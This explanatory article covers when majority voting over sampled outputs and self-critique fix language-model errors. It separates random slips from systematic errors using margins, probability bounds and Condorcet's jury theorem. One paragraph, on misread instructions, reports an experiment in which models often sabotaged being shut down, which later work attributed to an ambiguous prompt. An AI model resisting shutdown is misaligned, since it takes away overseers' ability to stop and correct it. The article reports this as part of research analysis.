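# Which errors self-consistency and self-critique can fix: random slips and systematic errors in language models

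## Sampling, voting and self-review in language models

A large language model is a program that continues text. Each continuation depends partly on chance, so the same model can give different answers to the same question, and some of them will be wrong. Two common remedies need only the model itself. In voting, also called self-consistency, a program asks the model the question many times and returns the most frequent answer. In self-critique, a program gives the model its own answer and asks it to look for mistakes and revise. Whether either method helps depends on the kind of mistake.

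Taking the most common of a model's replies can give the right answer to one version of a puzzle and the wrong answer to another. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) told leading models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is a sister too. When Alice has four brothers and one sister, the answer is 2, and this was the most common reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o over 60 trials. When she has four sisters and one brother, the answer is 5, but the most common reply was 4, which leaves out Alice. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, was right almost every time on the first version and almost never on the second. The prompt had already asked the models to think carefully and double-check their answers.

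Nezhurina and colleagues also asked how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer and requires the same addition. Models that had completely failed the original question got this one right nearly every time, so their mistake was in working out whose sisters to count, not in the arithmetic. A stray wrong reply to the first version is a random slip, because the model's most likely answer is correct, whereas the 4 in the second version is a systematic error, because the most likely answer is wrong.

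Newer models have done the same thing on other questions. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. With a bare prompt, the model recommended walking in all 20 trials, which is wrong because the car would stay at home. With a prompt that made it spell out the situation and the task before answering, it was right in 85 percent of trials. A model's most likely answer to a question can therefore change with the prompt. For this reason, an answer distribution, meaning the probability of each possible answer, is defined for a fixed model, prompt and sampling setting.

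Language models make similar errors on questions other than the car wash one. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions in which the numbers suggest a calculation but the task is impossible, such as lighting a lighter 50 metres under water. They kept questions that a model had already got wrong. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the error in 54.8 percent of them. Because of how the questions were selected, this figure doesn't estimate how often such errors occur in everyday use. It also doesn't show how often a model would fail the same question if asked repeatedly, which Jo's 20 trials measure.

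### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model converts each score *z* into a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

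The temperature *T* controls how varied the samples are. Suppose that at *T* = 1 one token has a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative has 0.2. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first token's probability to about 0.94, while raising the temperature to 2 lowers it to about 0.67. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens, for instance by sampling only from the 40 most likely.

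Temperature never changes which single token is most likely, but it can change which final answer is most likely, because the model usually writes a chain of reasoning between the question and the answer. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues popularised chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples and the model imitates them by writing out its steps before answering. Asked how many cars are in a car park if there are three and two more arrive, it writes that there are three already, that two more make 3 + 2 = 5, and only then that the answer is 5. Each new token depends on everything before it, so an unlucky draw in an earlier step can make the final answer wrong. More recent "reasoning models" write long chains of this kind without worked examples, because their developers trained them to.

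Many different chains can end in the same answer. The probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* is therefore a sum over all the chains *r* that lead to it:

P(*a* | *q*) = Σ P(*r*, *a* | *q*), summed over *r*.

Greedy decoding follows a single chain and ignores the total probability of each answer across all chains. Suppose one chain with a probability of 0.3 ends in 14, while seven others with a probability of 0.1 each end in 18. The most likely chain gives 14, but the most likely answer is 18, with a total probability of 0.7. A real question has too many possible chains to add up, but these totals can be estimated by sampling some chains and counting their answers.

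### Voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed exactly that as a replacement for greedy decoding. They first gave the model a prompt with a few worked examples (eight for arithmetic), each ending in the words "The answer is" and a result. They then drew 40 outputs independently, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model. A small program extracted the final answer from each output, which for arithmetic meant the first number after those closing words, and threw the reasoning away. The answer with the most votes won:

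chosen answer = arg max over *a* of Σ 1(*aᵢ* = *a*),

where *aᵢ* is the answer from sample *i* and the term 1(·) equals one when the two match and zero otherwise.

In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues work through a problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. Greedy decoding produces a solution that multiplies the seven eggs she uses by $2, giving $14. One of three sampled solutions makes the same mistake. The other two find that nine eggs are left, one by subtracting both numbers at once and the other by subtracting three and then four. The correct answer, $18, wins the vote two to one.

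All votes count equally here, although one could give more weight to outputs to which the model assigns a higher probability. Wang and colleagues tried this with Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Weighting by length-adjusted probability gave 74.1 percent correct, against 74.4 percent for the plain count. They found that the model assigned about equal probabilities to its correct and incorrect solutions, so the weights carried almost no information.

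The 2022 paper argues that the majority answer tends to be right because a hard problem has several valid routes to its one correct answer, whereas faulty reasoning is less likely to reach the same wrong answer twice. One of its examples asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Two seemingly independent routes give 25 miles. One subtracts both end sections from the total (60 − 20 − 15 = 25), and the other places the second stop at mile 45 and subtracts the first 20 miles (45 − 20 = 25). The greedy answer, 40, leaves out the final 15 miles.

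Wang and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis, and their results fit it on average, with gains over greedy decoding on every arithmetic benchmark they tried. But whether wrong answers scatter is an empirical matter for each question, because nothing in the procedure makes them do so. In the Alice puzzle, sample after sample takes the same shortcut, repeating the number of sisters given in the question, and reaches the same wrong number. A vote cannot distinguish this agreement from agreement between sound derivations.

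The method also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two essays almost never match word for word, so voting on free text requires a test of whether two outputs agree in meaning. Sampling also costs more money, since 40 samples require generating roughly 40 times as much text. Wang and colleagues recommended starting with 5 or 10 samples, which captured most of the gain.

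### Self-critique

Self-Refine (2023) is an early and much-imitated form of self-critique. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a loop in which the model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and then uses the feedback to write a new answer. The last two steps repeat until the output stops changing or a preset number of rounds is reached. The same model does every step, with no extra training.

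Researchers have used "self-correction" both for self-critique and for schemes in which a human, a search engine or a test program supplies the feedback. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, therefore distinguish "intrinsic" self-correction, which is self-critique in the strict sense because the model relies only on its own abilities. This definition also rules out using the answer key to decide when to stop revising, as some earlier experiments did. That method keeps the model from changing correct answers to wrong ones, but it cannot be used when nobody knows the answer.

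Their procedure for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, ran in one conversation. After the model's first answer, they told it to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and after the review they asked it to improve the answer accordingly. In one problem, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per guest, at $2 each, because a quarter of guests won't show up. The model first subtracted the four absentees and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which discounted the absentees twice and gave $18. Its review flagged a problem, and its revised answer multiplied 16 by 0.75 once, giving the correct $24. In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and yogurts are four for $5. The model's first answer, $75, was correct, but after the same instruction to find problems, it wrote that it had made a mistake and changed to a wrong answer.

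Unlike voting, self-critique thus changes the distribution from which the model draws its answer. Votes are repeated draws from one distribution, so more votes only make its most likely answer easier to identify. A revision comes from a different distribution because its prompt contains the first answer and the criticism as well as the question. The correct answer may be the most likely one in the new distribution when it was not in the old one, as with the gift bags, but the reverse can also happen. One round of review and revision takes three model calls and two rounds take five, so the fair comparison is with a vote over three or five samples, respectively.

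Studies differ widely in what the reviewer can see. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared four arrangements within one model, and *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added reviewers from other developers.

| Review | Material in front of the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Same conversation | The request, the drafting and the finished work |
| Same conversation, second pass | All of the above and the first review |
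| New session with the request | The request and the finished work |
| New session, work only | The finished work |
| Different model | The finished work, with or without the request |

The argument for reviewing work in a new session is that the drafting conversation anchors the model to its earlier decisions. Song tested this on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, each with five planted errors. The score was F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that are genuine. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 28.6 percent in a new session with only the work and 27.1 percent in a single review in the same conversation, a difference well within chance. Song had excluded one same-conversation run because its records looked unreliable; with that run included, the new session would have scored significantly higher. A second review in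 the same conversation did clearly worse, at 21.7 percent. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of removing the drafting conversation, because the reviewer in the new session doesn't see the original request either. For a maths problem, a new-session review has to include the question.

Reasoning models review some of their work without being prompted. In the middle of a chain, they may recheck a step or announce a change of approach. *FoE* (2026) defines a reflection as any unbroken stretch of a solution in which the model openly verifies or doubts its own work. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses a stricter classification prompt, which counts a step only if it comments on the reasoning itself, with phrases like "Let me reconsider", and never counts plain calculation. Both methods miss any check that the model doesn't announce. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reflections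 after a first candidate answer are "largely confirmatory and rarely corrective". These reflections are still part of each sampled output, so a vote over a reasoning model's outputs compares answers that have already been through some self-checking.

### Another meaning of "self-consistency"

Self-consistency always means voting here, but Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, use the term for agreement between a model's two roles, as generator of an output and as judge of it. In one of their tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the rewritten question. If it picks any other option, it counts as inconsistent. The test uses one output and one judgment, with no repeated sampling or voting.

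The confusion can lead readers to misinterpret results. Mancoridis and Hitzig report that the more self-consistent of their ten models were also more prone to a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This result has no bearing on voting, but a reader with the 2022 method in mind would take it as evidence against voting. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) used a plainer name for the same idea, "generator-validator consistency."

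"Self-consistency" can also mean giving the same answer when the context changes. Bartsch (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, measured this with number sequences that have more than one valid continuation, and found OpenAI's models consistent 67 to 82 percent of the time. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) distinguishes consistency over samples, where the prompt stays fixed and answers vary only by chance, from consistency over inputs, where the wording changes. A model can score perfectly on the first and poorly on the second. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the wrong advice about the car wash 20 times out of 20, but its answer changed when Jo altered the prompt.

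## What makes an error random or systematic

A systematic error, such as the 4 in the Alice puzzle, doesn't have to appear in every sample. It only has to be the model's most likely answer, whereas a random slip occurs on a question whose most likely answer is correct. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, express the difference as one number, the margin:

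margin = P(correct answer) − P(most likely wrong answer).

A large enough vote almost always returns the correct answer when the margin is positive and a wrong one when it is negative. When the margin is zero, the correct answer ties with a wrong one, and more samples don't settle which wins.

### Error rate, variation and the most likely answer

Three made-up questions illustrate the definitions. The fourth column gives the chance that two samples have different answers, which is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

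| Correct answer | Wrong answers | Margin | Chance that two samples differ | Result of a large vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Twelve with 5% each | +35 points | 81% | Correct |
| 40% | One with 50%, two with 5% each | −10 points | 59% | Wrong |
| 0% | One with 100% | −100 points | 0% | Wrong |

It is easy to confuse how often a model is wrong, how much its samples vary, and whether its most likely answer is correct. The model is wrong in 60 percent of samples on both of the first two questions, but voting works only on the first. The samples also vary most on that question. On the third question they don't vary at all, but they also wouldn't vary on a question the model always got right.

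Some wrong samples for the second question fit neither definition. The two answers with 5 percent each are not systematic errors, because neither is the most likely answer, and they are not random slips, because the most likely answer is also wrong. A vote eliminates them but still returns a wrong answer.

Real models often produce the first pattern. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 solutions from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to each of the 500 competition maths problems in MATH-500. The correct answer was the most common one on 45 percent of the problems, but it made up more than half of the samples on only 20 percent. That leaves 25 percent of the problems where the vote was right even though the model was wrong at least half the time, because the wrong answers were scattered.

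Li and Long found the second pattern on the same problems, using nine solutions per problem from each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A wrong answer received more votes than the correct one on 28.4 percent of problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, these included 6.6 percent of all problems where at least one of the nine solutions was correct. Nine samples give only a rough estimate of the distribution, so the true margin may have been positive on some of these problems.

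The definitions assume that a model has a stable answer distribution for each question, and two measurements support this. Bay and Yearick compared five sampling sessions and found that the share of correct solutions to a given problem varied little more than chance would produce. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) ran small models through sets of questions 30 to 100 times and looked for groups of questions that the models got right on the same runs and wrong on the others. Ali found no such groups when every answer had its own random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws, but did find them when all the questions in a run shared a seed. Sharing a seed can therefore make independent slips look connected.

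### Changing more than the random draws

JCGM, which maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably when a measurement is repeated. Whether an error is systematic therefore depends on what counts as a repetition, because an error that stays fixed under one kind may vary under another. For a language model, repeating usually means sampling again with the same prompt, but it can also mean changing the order of the options, the wording, the training run or the model.

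Suppose two models answer a multiple-choice question about the capital of Australia, with the options A (Sydney), B (Canberra), C (Melbourne) and D (Perth), and both answer "A" in every sample. One model always picks option A, whichever city is listed there, while the other always picks Sydney, wherever it is listed. If only the random draws change between samples, both models make the same systematic error, and their answers don't show that the causes differ.

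Now a program rotates the options so that each city is option A a quarter of the time. The model with the letter preference names each city in 25 percent of its answers. Its margin is zero, and even a slight tendency towards Canberra would make the vote correct. The other model still answers Sydney every time.

Rewording the question might help this second model. Suppose it answers Canberra whenever the question mentions parliament, and six of ten wordings do. Canberra is then the most likely answer over all ten wordings, and answering Sydney to one of the other four is a random slip. If the model answers Sydney to all ten, its developer could retrain it on the same text with a different random seed. The preference for Sydney might disappear if it arose by chance in the first training run, but it would probably return if the training text makes that mistake likely.

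The last option is to ask a different model. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined questions on which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample. Meta's Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of them, so most of these errors were not systematic across both models.

A vote finds the most frequent answer across whatever varies between repetitions. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves this for votes over randomly altered versions of a model, and the same proof applies to votes over samples from one unaltered model. If every sample uses the same prompt, a vote therefore can't correct an error that the prompt causes.

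Changing the temperature doesn't solve this problem. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out that a low temperature makes repeated runs more alike but doesn't reduce differences between prompts or models. A high temperature may not produce variety. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model rated how people would understand sentences with words like "only", and its ratings stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. When one answer has nearly all the probability, repeated sampling keeps returning it. Sampling one model many times therefore differs from asking many people, who may interpret a sentence differently.

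*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures several of these sources of variation in the scores that language models give to other models' responses. Repeating the same call reduces only the noise between calls. Reducing the variation due to wording requires averaging over more wordings, and reducing the variation due to the choice of judge model requires averaging over more judges. On 141 responses from a safety test, the choice among three judge models accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average score, while noise between repeated calls accounted for less than 0.5 percent.

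The effect of wording differs widely between tests. In Messing's experiment, four versions of the prompt for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, gave average accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 percent. Earlier research that Messing cites found a spread of 76 percentage points from formatting alone. Average accuracy can also stay about the same when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

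Chemists face the same issue when a test returns a category instead of a number. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) gives an example in its glossary entry for *systematic examination error*, where the correct category is B. One set of results contains 8 Bs, 9 Cs, 8 Ds and 4 Es, and another contains 16 Bs, 9 Cs and 4 Es. IUPAC counts both C and E as systematic errors because they appear in both sets. Under the narrower definition used for voting, C is a systematic error only where it is more likely than B. C leads B by one result in the first set and trails it by seven in the second, so a single small set can easily give the wrong impression of which is more likely.

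### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide the error of a numerical estimate in a similar way. Let *t* be the true value and *y* an estimate that varies between attempts, with an average of *ȳ*. Then

average of (*y* − *t*)² = (*ȳ* − *t*)² + average of (*y* − *ȳ*)².

The first term on the right is the squared bias, and the second is the variance. Suppose the true value is 10 and a method gives 12 half the time and 14 the other half. The average estimate is 13, so the squared bias is 9, the variance is 1 and the expected squared error is 10. Averaging *k* independent estimates divides the variance by *k* but leaves the bias unchanged. As *k* grows, the expected squared error falls from 10 towards 9.

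Averaging independent estimates never increases the expected squared error, but voting can increase the error rate when answers are either right or wrong. Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* extends bias and variance to this case by replacing the average with the most frequent answer. The bias is 0 if that answer is correct and 1 if it is wrong. The variance, *V*, is the probability that an attempt gives a different answer from the most frequent one.

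If the most frequent answer is correct, the error rate is *V*. If it is wrong and there are only two possible answers, the error rate is 1 − *V*, because every answer that differs from it is correct. More variance then means fewer errors. With more than two possible answers, some of the differing answers are also wrong, so variance reduces errors less. The error rate is then 1 − *cV*, where *c* is the share of differing answers that are correct.

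These formulas explain the first two made-up questions. On the first, *V* is 60 percent, and the errors all come from variance. On the second, *V* is 50 percent and the correct answer accounts for 40 of those 50 percentage points, so *c* is 0.8 and the error rate is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent. A large vote removes the variance in both cases, which changes the error rate from 60 percent to zero on the first question and to 100 percent on the second.

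Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, had found the same effect in programs that estimate the probability of one of two categories and then choose the more probable one. Suppose the true probability is 0.9 and a program's estimates average 0.6. The bias is large but harmless, because 0.6 is still above 0.5. If the true probability is 0.51 and the estimates average 0.49, the bias is tiny, but the program usually chooses the less probable category, and reducing the variance makes it do so more often.

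In this older research, the estimates vary because a program learns from different training data each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead measure how much of a fixed model's error is variance. On multiple-choice tests, they vary both the random draws and the worked examples in the prompt. If one set of examples leads the model to a wrong answer and other sets don't, they count that error as variance. But the error is systematic for a vote in which every sample has the same misleading examples.

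### Where systematic errors come from

Some systematic errors probably come from misconceptions in the training text. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model they tested was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people. Larger models generally did worse on these questions but better on similar trivia questions that didn't involve misconceptions. This suggests that the larger models had learned the false beliefs, since trouble with the question format would have affected both sets. But the models are now old, and the test doesn't measure how often one model repeats the same falsehood. Tan and colleagues suggested that misconceptions in training data are one cause of the errors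 that models repeat in every sample, but they didn't test this.

A model may also give a wrong answer because its words are more common. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode text written in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51 percent of the time when the decoded text was a likely sequence of words and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. The decoding procedure is the same in both cases, so the gap shows that the probability of the output affects accuracy even when it should be irrelevant. These results don't show whether repeated attempts would produce the same wrong text, but a pull towards common wording is a reason to think they might.

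In multiple-choice tests, an option's position can affect a model's answer more than its content does. Ali gave 24 models 500 MMLU questions in four versions, moving every option to a new letter each time. Llama-3.2-1B answered "A" in 81 percent of its replies to the original version. It was accurate when the correct answer was at A but did worse than random guessing when the correct answer was at any other letter. Gemma-2-9B was about equally accurate at every letter. Ali also counted how often each model was right in all four versions. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference would do this at most once in 256 questions on average.

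Missing knowledge can lead to either random or systematic errors. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) state that a model lacking a fact fails the same way in every sample, while reasoning mistakes vary. They take this rule from an earlier paper and don't test it, and both parts of it have exceptions. A model that doesn't know a fact may guess differently each time. In the Alice puzzle, the question contains every necessary fact, yet models repeat the same reasoning mistake.

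Ali's statistical models of guessing illustrate the second exception. One assumes that a language model that doesn't know the answer chooses each of the four letters with equal probability, so no wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. Another allows for letter preferences, and its best fit for Llama-3.2-1B puts 90 percent of the guesses on A. If repeated samples followed the same pattern, most guesses on a question whose correct answer is C would be A. The same lack of knowledge would then produce a systematic error instead of random ones.

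Misreading the question or the instructions can also cause an error that more samples won't fix. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers told models to solve a series of problems and to allow someone to shut them down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown. Other researchers later found that this behaviour largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. Graham and colleagues conclude that the original prompt was ambiguous and that samples varied in how they resolved the ambiguity. If most samples follow the unintended reading, a majority vote will select an answer based on that reading.

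Samples can vary without any of them being wrong. Graham and colleagues also describe a test that forced models to choose which of two countries' citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so some of the earlier variation may have come from a lack of preference. The margin is meaningless for such a question because there is no correct answer.

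## What voting over repeated samples can and cannot correct

When a program samples a model 40 times, each sample starts from the same prompt, uses new random draws, and has no access to the others. For a given model, prompt and question, the answers are therefore independent, like repeated rolls of one loaded die. If you know how the die is loaded, the first ten rolls don't help you predict the eleventh. This independence is enough to work out what a vote does on any one question.

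### One question

As the number of samples grows, the chance that voting selects the model's most likely answer approaches one. This can be shown by keeping a running score between that answer and one rival. Each sample adds a point if it gives the most likely answer, subtracts a point if it gives the rival, and otherwise leaves the score unchanged. The average change per sample is the difference between the two probabilities, which is positive. By the law of large numbers, the score per sample approaches that difference, so the chance that the rival is level or ahead shrinks towards zero. The same is true of every other rival, so if there are finitely many, the chance that any of them is level or ahead also shrinks towards zero. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) proved convergence this way in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*. The proof does not require the most likely answer to be correct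 or to have more than half of the probability.

How many samples a vote needs depends on the margin. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the correct one leads by a margin *d*. The score then moves up or down by one point with each sample and rises by *d* on average. The vote can fail only if the total after *N* samples is zero or less, which means that the average change fell short of its expected value by at least *d*. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance of such a shortfall:

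P(vote fails) ≤ exp(−*N d*²/2).

Setting the right-hand side to 5 percent gives *N* = 2 ln(20)/*d*², or about 6/*d*². A margin of 0.4 then requires 38 samples, and a margin of 0.1 requires about 600. These numbers are higher than necessary. When the two answers have probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, the exact failure rate falls below 5 percent at 17 samples, and at 55 and 45 percent it does so at about 270. Small margins still require many samples by either calculation. With a margin of 0.1, a vote over 41 samples fails about 26 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a single sample.

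Li and Long give a sharper limit that also covers questions with more than two answers. If *m* is the number of possible answers, *u* the probability of the correct one and *v* that of its strongest rival, then

P(vote fails) ≤ (*m* − 1) exp(−*Ns*), where *s* = −ln(1 − (√*u* − √*v*)²).

For the earlier made-up question with twelve wrong answers at 5 percent each, 30 samples bring the limit below 5 percent. A two-answer question with the same margin of 0.35 needs 46. Voting needs fewer samples when errors are scattered because most wrong samples don't add to the count of any one wrong answer.

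When a model's most likely answer is wrong, the chance that the vote returns the correct one shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. Chen and colleagues give an example from AVERITEC, a collection of claims to fact-check, in which GPT-3.5 chose the correct verdict 34 percent of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56 percent of the time. By Li and Long's formula, a vote over 110 samples is right less than 5 percent of the time in this case.

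The leading answer's margin differs between questions, so drawing the same number of samples for each one wastes tokens. Li and Long tested early stopping with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the GSM8K word problems. Stopping when one answer led by three votes, or after nine samples, was as accurate as always drawing 17 samples and used 21 percent of the tokens.

They also worked out that the ideal way to divide a fixed budget is to give most of the samples to questions where the correct answer has a small lead, and no extra samples to questions where a wrong answer leads. In practice, a program has to estimate the margins from a few initial samples, which don't show whether the leading answer is correct. On 659 problems, this method made 42 errors with an average of about eight samples per problem, compared with 44 errors when using nine samples for every problem. With a budget of five samples per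 problem, its error rate was 8 percent, compared with 7 percent for uniform sampling, because the three initial samples used up most of the budget.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The result for two answers is much older than language models. In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet analysed groups that choose by majority between two alternatives, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives his theorem two conditions:

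- The voters are right or wrong independently of one another.
- Every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.

Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right increases with group size (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches one.

In a large group, the majority is almost certain to be right even if each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if each voter is right with a probability of 0.51, a majority of 100,000 voters is right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. By symmetry, if each voter is right with a probability of 0.49, the majority is almost certain to be wrong, and the best group size is one.

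Dietrich and Spiekermann take this near-infallibility as a sign that the conditions rarely hold at the same time. They imagine a government asking its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The advisers don't talk to one another, but they all read the same misleading figures, which make the banks look healthy, so most of them make the same mistake. Their votes are independent only if the shared evidence is taken as given. But given that evidence, each adviser is more likely to be wrong than right, so the second condition fails.

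When a language model is sampled repeatedly, the question and the prompt are the shared evidence. The samples are independent for a given question, so Condorcet's theorem supports voting on questions where the model's chance of being right is above one half. That chance may be below one half on some questions even if the average over a benchmark is above it. The high average doesn't justify voting on those questions, because the samples are not independent when considered over the whole benchmark.

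### Easy and hard questions together

Suppose every question in a benchmark has two possible answers. A sample has an 80 percent chance of being correct on half of the questions, which are easy for the model, and a 40 percent chance on the other half, which are hard. The table shows the exact accuracy of a vote.

| Samples per question | Easy half | Hard half | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
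| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 63.0% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 15.4% | 57.7% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 2.1% | 51.0% |

As samples are added, accuracy on the whole benchmark first rises, then falls toward 50 percent, which is worse than not voting. It rises at first because the correct answer leads by a large margin on the easy questions, so a few votes remove most of the random slips. After that, the easy questions have little left to gain, while the hard questions, where the wrong answer leads by a smaller margin, keep getting worse. Going from five samples to seven raises accuracy by 2.5 points on the easy half and lowers it by 2.8 points on the hard half.

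Chen and colleagues gave this explanation for a pattern they had found in real data. When they increased the number of GPT-3.5's votes on 500 AVERITEC claims from 2 to 1,000, accuracy rose and then fell. It improved on the claims where the correct verdict was the most likely one and declined on the others. They also derived a formula for the best number of samples on a benchmark with two levels of difficulty. For the example above, the formula gives 5.4, and the best odd number of samples is five.

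Accuracy can also fall first and then rise. If 40 percent of the questions have an 85 percent chance of a correct sample and the rest have a 10 percent chance, accuracy drops from 40 percent with one sample to about 39 percent with three, then climbs back towards 40. The wrong answer's lead on the hard questions is larger than the right answer's lead on the easy ones, so most of the loss on the hard questions comes within the first few votes.

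*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless lists as a key property of self-consistency that "accuracy improves monotonically with N", the number of samples. When there are two possible answers, this is true of any question the model answers correctly more often than not, but it isn't true of benchmarks in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would be true if, for every distance from 50%, voters' probability of being correct were that far above 50% at least as often as that far below. The example violates this condition because half of its questions are ten points below 50% and none are ten points above.

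On any benchmark, the accuracy of an unlimited vote is the share of questions with a positive margin, plus the share that have a margin of zero and that the tie-breaking rule decides correctly. The accuracy of a single sample is the average probability of a correct answer across the questions. Either accuracy can be higher, and the vote's accuracy can't be calculated from the single-sample accuracy alone.

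### Why independent samples look correlated

Researchers often attribute the limits of voting to correlation between a model's samples. In the example, pooling the questions produces such a correlation, even though the samples on any given question are independent.

Suppose a tester picks a question at random without knowing which half it comes from, and draws two samples. If the first sample is correct, there is a two-thirds chance that the question is an easy one, so the second sample is correct with a probability of 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or 66.7 percent. If the first sample is wrong, the chance of an easy question is only one quarter, and the second sample is correct with a probability of 50 percent. The difference between 66.7 and 50 percent is the correlation, 0.167. It also equals the variance of the model's accuracy across questions, divided by the variance of a single right-or-wrong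 result:

correlation = 0.04 / (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.167.

The first sample doesn't influence the second. It only gives the tester information about the question.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses such a correlation to show that the share of correct votes still varies however many voters there are. If the average accuracy is *p* and the correlation is *ρ*, the variance of that share approaches *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ* as the number of voters grows. Here the limit is 0.04. The standard deviation is therefore 0.2, because with many samples the share settles at 0.8 on easy questions and 0.4 on hard ones, each 0.2 away from the average of 0.6.

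The size of the correlation doesn't determine whether voting works. If the two accuracies were 95 and 55 percent, the correlation would rise to 0.213, but a large vote would get every question right because the correct answer leads on all of them. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule for two answers. If shared circumstances never push the voters' accuracy down to one half or below, a large enough majority is always right, and correlation only increases the number of votes needed. If they sometimes push it below one half, the error rate of a large vote approaches the probability that they do. The paper also converts correlation into an effective number of votes, but on any single question in the example, every sample counts as a full vote.

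Arbuzov and colleagues, by contrast, treat the benefit of voting as dependent on the correlation between samples' errors. In their formula, voting gives no gain when the correlation is one, and the error rate falls exponentially as samples are added when it is zero. But on the hard half of the example, errors within each question are uncorrelated and voting makes the model worse. Their expression for zero correlation gives the probability that every sample is wrong, but a vote can fail when only some are. They also claim that the correlation in the 2022 self-consistency results is near zero, without measuring it.

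Pooling easy and hard questions also breaks an assumption behind a result in favour of voting. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) proved that when all voters are equally accurate, no rule for combining their answers does better than choosing the most common one. They apply this to repeated samples from one model, and their proof assumes that the samples are independent given which option is correct.

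In the example, the more popular answer is right when a large vote splits 80 to 20 and wrong when it splits 60 to 40. Choosing the less popular answer whenever the split is near 60 to 40 would therefore get every question right. A program could adopt this rule only after someone had marked the model's answers to similar questions, and real benchmarks don't divide so neatly.

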